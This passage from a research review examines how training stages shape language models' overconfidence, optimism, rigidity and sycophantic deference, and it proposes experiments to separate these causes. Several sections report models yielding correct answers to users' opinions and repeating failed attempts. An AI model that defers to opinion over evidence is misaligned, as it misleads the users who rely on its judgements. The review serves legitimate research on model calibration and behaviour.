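The trend is clear, although the order isn't strict, and it was similar in most of their other tests. A developer could apparently use it to choose a model that tends towards underconfidence. But the large gaps at the top may have a simpler cause than a reward that favours overconfidence. The model's confidence started at an average of 95%, and a weak penalty does little to change it. If the model's true chance of being right is 67%, claiming 95% instead lowers its expected reward by 0.078 with the Brier penalty and by only 0.008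 under Overconfidence-1000. The correctness reward doesn't penalise the inflated figure, and in theory it favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Repeating the experiment with a model that starts out underconfident would separate the two explanations, because that model should stay underconfident if weak penalties merely preserve its initial confidence.

Researchers also disagree about whether improving calibration lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest reward is both accurate and calibrated. Ma and colleagues prove that, for an overconfident model whose confident answers are more often right, a training step towards accuracy works against calibration. These results are compatible because the first concerns the best policy and the second concerns the steps taken during training. Ma and colleagues also found that the Brier reward lowered accuracy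 on competition mathematics compared with plain GRPO. Their own method, which applies separate rewards to the reasoning tokens and the stated-confidence tokens, matched plain GRPO's accuracy and reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

### Confidence habits that survive training

Even a well-designed reward can only score the confidence levels that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

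They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the Brier penalty. Calibration error fell but discrimination didn't improve, because the model mostly shifted between the few confidence values it used most often. Afterwards, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their explanation is that training pushes on a number in proportion to how often the model gives it. Suppose the true chance is 60% and the model can answer "60%" or "95%". If it answers "60%" in one attempt out of 100, the push towards that number is about 25 times weaker than if it gave each answer half the time. If it never answers "60%", training can't reinforce that answer, even though it would earn a higher reward.

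This obstacle can evidently be overcome. Tan and colleagues' Qwen model also started with an average stated confidence of 95%, but training with the Brier penalty lowered it to 69% and raised the model's discrimination from 0.60 to 0.82. Its stated confidence may have varied more at the start than that of Wang and colleagues' model, and the two experiments also differed in model, data and training settings. Wang and colleagues found low variety in stated confidence under other calibration rewards too, so the problem isn't specific to the Brier penalty.

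Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the overall success rate and its own result. If 60% of the attempts succeed, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The training data include equal numbers of responses at every target, so the model practises the whole range. It copies the reasoning only from correct responses. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, and accuracy was about the same.

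Other recent methods change how the model reports its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) computes confidence directly from the model instead of sampling a number, so training can adjust the value continuously and teach the model a confidence level, such as 60%, that it has never written. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration on both mathematics and code.

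## How training could make models optimistic or rigid

Researchers have traced overconfidence through the stages of training in some detail, but they know much less about where optimism and rigidity come from. Optimism could arise if the text that models learn from describes good outcomes more often than they happen, or if preference tuning rewards encouraging answers.

### Positive text and encouraging rewards

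In 1969 Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis that human communication leans positive. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, had people rate the emotional content of 100,000 words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages. The ratings were positive on average, and this bias hardly depended on how often people used a word.

Whether a model overestimates good outcomes depends more on which outcomes people write about than on how positive their words are. "We had hoped for a wonderful result" uses positive words to report a failure. Suppose 40 of every 100 new restaurants survive, and people write about half of the survivors but only a fifth of the failures. The text then contains 20 survivors and 12 failures, so a model trained to predict it would learn a survival rate of about 63%. Text about air travel is skewed towards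 bad outcomes, because newspapers report crashes and ignore safe landings. If training text is the cause, models should be optimistic about some subjects and pessimistic about others. Base models should also make these errors before any tuning, and base models from different developers should make similar ones, since they learn from much the same web pages.

If preference tuning is the cause, the base model should have little valence bias and the tuned version should have more. The bias should grow much more during training on people's preferences than during training on automatic checks. It should also be larger for the user's own plans than for a stranger's, because judges have more reason to like encouragement about their own plans. Cho and Koshiyama found almost no difference between the wordings "a person" and "you" in two models, which counts slightly against this explanation. But their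 standard prompt described the models as outside observers and instructed them to ignore whether an outcome was good or bad, which may have suppressed any encouragement.

### Eleven base models and their chat versions

Cho and Koshiyama also ran their paired questions on eleven base models and the chat versions built from them. The table gives each model's Skew, the amount by which the sum of its estimates for success and failure exceeds 100.

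| Model | Base | Chat | Change | Usable base answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
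| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | at least 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

All five Qwen models scored lower after tuning, and all four Llama models scored higher, by 15 to 41 points. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training (everything after pretraining) sets the direction of the bias, and does so differently in each family. The two versions of each model share their architecture and pretraining, so post-training did change the answers, but the comparison can't identify which stage was responsible. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesise that Qwen's rewards emphasised truthfulness and Llama's emphasised helpfulness, while Gemma 2 learned from the outputs of a larger model. Testing this would require copies of a model saved after each stage.

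The families also differ in pretraining, so the opposite shifts may depend on the base models as well as on the tuning. Cross-tuning, which swaps the tuning data or recipe between base models, can separate the two effects. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on different instruction datasets and compared their cognitive biases. The biases clustered by base model, and the instruction data had a limited effect. Nobody seems to have measured Skew after tuning a Llama base model with Qwen's recipe, or a Qwen base model with Llama's.

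Pretraining can affect the reward that a model receives during tuning, because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma. The Llama-based models leaned towards words about agency, such as achievement and control, while the Gemma-based models leaned towards words about communion, such as warmth and friendship. More preference data narrowed the gap, but in one set of reward models the gap remained large after more than 630,000 comparisons. Two developers who collect the same human judgements could therefore still push their models in different directions if they build their reward models from different pretrained models.

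Some of the base models' scores may have little to do with judging probabilities. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored −33.7, so its estimates of success and failure added up to about 66. A model that ignored the scenario and wrote "33" every time would score about the same. The 41-point rise may therefore mean only that the chat version had learned to answer the question. Three of the base models also gave a low share of usable answers, which makes their scores less reliable. Cho and Koshiyama report that the two larger Llama models failed because of the answer format, and did so equally often for good and bad outcomes, so their results are more trustworthy than Mistral's.

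Post-training moved the bias score closer to zero in five of the eleven pairs and further away in six. The six include Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, although the paper describes post-training as compressing the bias in all five Qwen pairs.

Because Skew is twice the affirmation bias, these changes leave open whether post-training made any of the models more optimistic. The same answers could settle that, since the unknown share of good outcomes again cancels when the two versions are compared:

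$$\text{change in valence bias}=\frac{\Delta P(\text{good})-\Delta P(\text{bad})}{2}$$

Here Δ is the chat version's average estimate minus the base version's. Llama-3.1-70B's Skew rose by 15.2 points. If only its estimates of success rose, its valence bias rose by 7.6 points, but if only its estimates of failure rose, its valence bias fell by 7.6 points and tuning made the model more pessimistic. The paper gives only the sum of the two changes for these pairs. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone could calculate the two changes separately without running a model. Some uncertainty would remain over the answers of exactly 50 that they exclude.

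### Lenient verdicts on research proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether tuning makes models favour positive verdicts. Ho and colleagues removed the results from 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and asked 12 models whether each research plan was sound. They used the conference reviewers' scores to label each plan sound or weak. The models approved 92% of the sound plans and 74% of the weak ones, or about 84% overall, although only 58% were labelled sound. Because the reviewers had seen the full papers, Ho and colleagues also had researchers judge 327 of the plans without the rest of the paper. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged weak.

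The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B behaved almost identically, each approving about 81% of the weak proposals, so instruction tuning didn't create the leniency in that model. This fits the training-text explanation better than the reward explanation, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

A lenient verdict also depends on where the model draws the line between sound and unsound, so it isn't quite an optimistic forecast. When the prompt told models to default to "low soundness", they approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but also only 36% of the strong ones. Asking for the probability that a panel of experts would find each proposal sound, and separately for the probability that it wouldn't, would make the result easier to interpret.

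### Copying and weak updating before tuning

Rigidity takes several forms, which need not share a cause. Perseveration may start with copying, which pretraining encourages. A name or phrase that appears once in a document is likely to appear again, so a model lowers its prediction error by learning to repeat earlier text. That habit would explain why Gumaan's small models became more likely to write a failed tool call once it was in the transcript. The effect was weaker in larger models because they copied less, not because they made better use of the error message. Gumaan tested only instruction-tuned models, so the origin in pretraining is an inference. Running the same test on base models, which can also continue a transcript, would check it.

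Under-updating also seems to exist before tuning, since Imran and colleagues found it in base models. There is little evidence on whether later training makes it better or worse. Cho and Koshiyama gave five finished models scenarios in which the evidence grew stronger step by step. In English, 28% to 33% of the comparisons between steps went the wrong way. The same models rarely broke a simpler rule, that two things happening together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Cho and Koshiyama infer that post-training corrects the simpler error more readily. But they ran neither test on base models, so the difference may have existed before post-training.

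### Narrowing during later training

Later training also reduces the variety of a model's answers. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured this in Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have published a copy from each training stage. They sampled 30 answers to each of 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly. After pretraining, 17.8% of the requests got the same answer in at least 20 of the 30 samples. This share rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning, which is often blamed for this narrowing, added the least.

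These figures don't measure rigidity, because the models received no evidence against their answers. Vo and colleagues also put each request into 30 everyday scenarios, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation, and most of the narrowing that tuning had added disappeared. The share of requests with a dominant answer that persisted across scenarios rose only from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of training, while the share with a dominant answer that didn't persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. A rigid model would keep its answer when the circumstances changed, but tuning mostly added preferences that changed with the scenario.

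Narrowing could still cause perseveration when the request stays the same and the only new information is that the last answer was wrong. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this with models trained by reinforcement learning on single answers. When the user replied with little more than "try again", a pretrained model changed its answer over successive turns, while a model trained this way repeated its first one. The share of distinct answers fell after reinforcement learning in all the published models compared, by amounts that varied with training method and model size. This is the most direct evidence that a stage of training increases perseveration. However, the feedback contained almost no information, so the result is only weak evidence of how such models respond to a detailed correction.

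Reinforcement learning may also make models go back to a familiar method against instructions. Jang and colleagues found the largest effects when they switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Because the model's weights stay fixed, those comparisons show the effect of long reasoning and give only indirect evidence about training. They also compared two reasoning models with related chat models that have different weights. The table gives accuracy among responses that showed an understanding of the unusual condition.

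| Chat model → reasoning model | Puzzles | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 41% → 39% | 59% → 49% | 56% → 48% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 66% → 52% | 55% → 49% | 61% → 49% |

All six figures fall, but most of the drops are close to the margins of error. If every response counts, QwQ-32B solved more of the puzzles than the chat model (38% against 30%), because it understood the condition far more often, and DeepSeek R1's deficit on the puzzles shrinks from 14 points to 3. Training for reasoning may have made these models more likely to drop a condition they had understood, but it also made them better at understanding the condition, at least on the puzzles.

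Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that reinforcement learning reduces rigidity, but by rigidity they mean that an answer stays the same when they delete a sentence from the model's own reasoning. Deleting one sentence changed o4-mini's answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's at most 15% of the time. The two findings are compatible because, if a model's answer depends heavily on its reasoning, the answer will follow when the reasoning drifts back to a familiar method. The link to reinforcement learning is less certain, because companies disclose little about their training and Basu and Chakraborty classified at least one model by how it behaved. They also cite an experiment in which rewarding only correctness made answers depend less on the reasoning, by 10 to 14 points.

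### Practice at correcting mistakes

Models may also revise their answers badly because they get little practice at it in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores single answers, so the model is never rewarded for using feedback on a failed attempt. If this is the cause, adding rounds of feedback to training should help.

Experiments disagree about whether simple feedback over several turns helps models reason better. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* reports that asking a model to try again is enough to improve its revisions. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared training on single answers with training over several turns, using school-level arithmetic problems and three rules for rewarding the turns, and found that multi-turn training helped little. Recent models make few mistakes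 on such problems, which may have left little to improve.

That study tested models over several turns with feedback, and also gave them the same number of independent attempts without feedback. Every experiment of this kind needs this control, because a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 97% of the time. Rising accuracy over five turns therefore suggests that a model used the feedback only if the model solves more problems than it would in five independent attempts.

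Training on the revisions themselves, as Atwell and colleagues did, looks more promising. But a remedy's success doesn't show what caused the problem, since this training could improve updating even if the model had learned to under-update from its pretraining text.

### Training that makes models give in

Preference tuning may push in the other direction, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions that included someone's opinion on the answer. It measured the influence of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. The late heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same influence in both versions, averaging 0.118 and 0.117 for the ten strongest. The heads that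 carry the stated opinion already existed in the base model, but post-training strengthened them.

So the tendency to defer starts in pretraining, and in this model later training amplified it. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't establish that preference tuning was responsible, but it suggests that training can make a model respond more to opinions without making it respond more to evidence. The same model might then abandon a correct answer when a user objects and resubmit a patch that has failed its tests. An evaluator who averaged the two behaviours could find that the model revises its work about as often as it should.

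### Beliefs about the self as a shared cause

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, a study from October 2026, provides the best evidence that one kind of training can affect several of these behaviours together. It is based on Aaron Beck's theory in clinical psychology that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and decides whether to try. The researchers had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone holding each of six beliefs, three negative (worthless, unlovable and incapable) and their three positive counterparts. They then fine-tuned copies of ten open models, training each copy on about 343 reactions from a single belief.

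They tested how three of the models behaved on unrelated tasks. The table compares copies trained on "incapable" reactions with copies trained on "capable" ones. For Llama, it gives the range over three training runs.

| Incapable minus capable | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" to factual questions | +7 to +9 points | +16 points | +12 points |
| Stopping after being told an answer is wrong | +12 to +14 points | +9 points | +12 points |
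| Expecting bad treatment from others | +8 to +9 points | +8 points | +9 points |
| Stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 9 | −2.3 | −1.5 | −0.7 |

The "incapable" copies still had the relevant knowledge. When they could not answer "I don't know", they got about as many of the factual questions right as the "capable" copies did. But training on a few hundred remarks about late buses and similar events had changed how likely they were to choose that answer. On questions that both copies of Qwen3-8B got right, the "incapable" copy gave "I don't know" a probability of 20%, compared with 4% for the "capable" copy.

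These behaviours correspond only loosely to overconfidence, optimism and rigidity. The "I don't know" answers are close to a measure of confidence, since accuracy stayed about the same. Expecting bad treatment resembles pessimism, but there are no real outcomes to compare it with. Stopping after being told an answer is wrong isn't rigidity, because a model that stops neither repeats its mistake nor corrects it.

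The study has very little evidence on updating. Its questionnaire included items on how the model responds to evidence against its belief, and replies to these shifted towards the trained belief by 8 to 19 points. The researchers excluded these items from the main analysis because 60 of the 343 training examples had asked something similar. The test of pushback described earlier showed a clear effect only in Llama.

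A general change of tone explains part of the pattern, since all three negative beliefs lowered stated confidence and raised expectations of bad treatment. The effect on "I don't know" was more specific, and it was largest for the beliefs about competence in every set of copies. The table compares trained copies with each other and not with the original model, so it can't show whether "capable" reactions made a model overconfident or "incapable" ones made it underconfident.

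Developers train assistants on first-person examples of the character they want, so a cheerful, self-assured character could plausibly raise both a model's confidence and its forecasts of good outcomes. Fine-tuning may not be necessary, since stating the belief in the prompt reproduced the behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. The shared cause may therefore be the character a model is playing, which a developer can change without retraining.

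### Experiments that would separate the causes

An easy first step would be to run the crossed test with working and broken patches on the "capable" and "incapable" copies. If one character causes all three errors, the "capable" copy should give higher probabilities to outcomes the user wants, be more confident in its forecasts in both directions, and revise them less after a failed check. The errors should also extend to other programmers' patches, because training on these reactions shifted the models' judgements of other people roughly as much as their judgements of themselves. If the "capable" copy is more confident than the "incapable" one but has the same valence bias and update ratio, confidence has a separate cause, at least in this kind of training.

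Even a clear result would show only that the errors *can* share a cause. Finding out whether they do in ordinary training would take a larger experiment, starting from one base model whose later stages are public, such as Olmo 3. Researchers would change three things independently:

- **Encouragement.** The preference judgements either favour encouraging answers or ignore tone, with confident wording equally common in both.
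- **Confidence.** The reward either counts correctness alone or also penalises miscalibrated confidence.
- **Correction.** The model either answers each problem once or gets further attempts after feedback. The feedback could follow *MulFeRL* (2026), in which it identifies errors and suggests repairs without revealing the answer.

That makes eight combinations, or 24 training runs with three repeats of each. If the causes are distinct, rewarding encouragement should change valence bias, the penalty should change the gap between confidence and accuracy, and practice at correction should change the update ratio. Each should have little effect on the other two scores. If there is a shared cause, changing one part of training should move several scores, and the sizes of those changes should be correlated across the 24 runs.

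The researchers would need to compare runs of similar accuracy, since a more capable model might improve on every score for unrelated reasons. They should also measure the scores after each training stage, because a bias that preference tuning adds could disappear during reinforcement learning.
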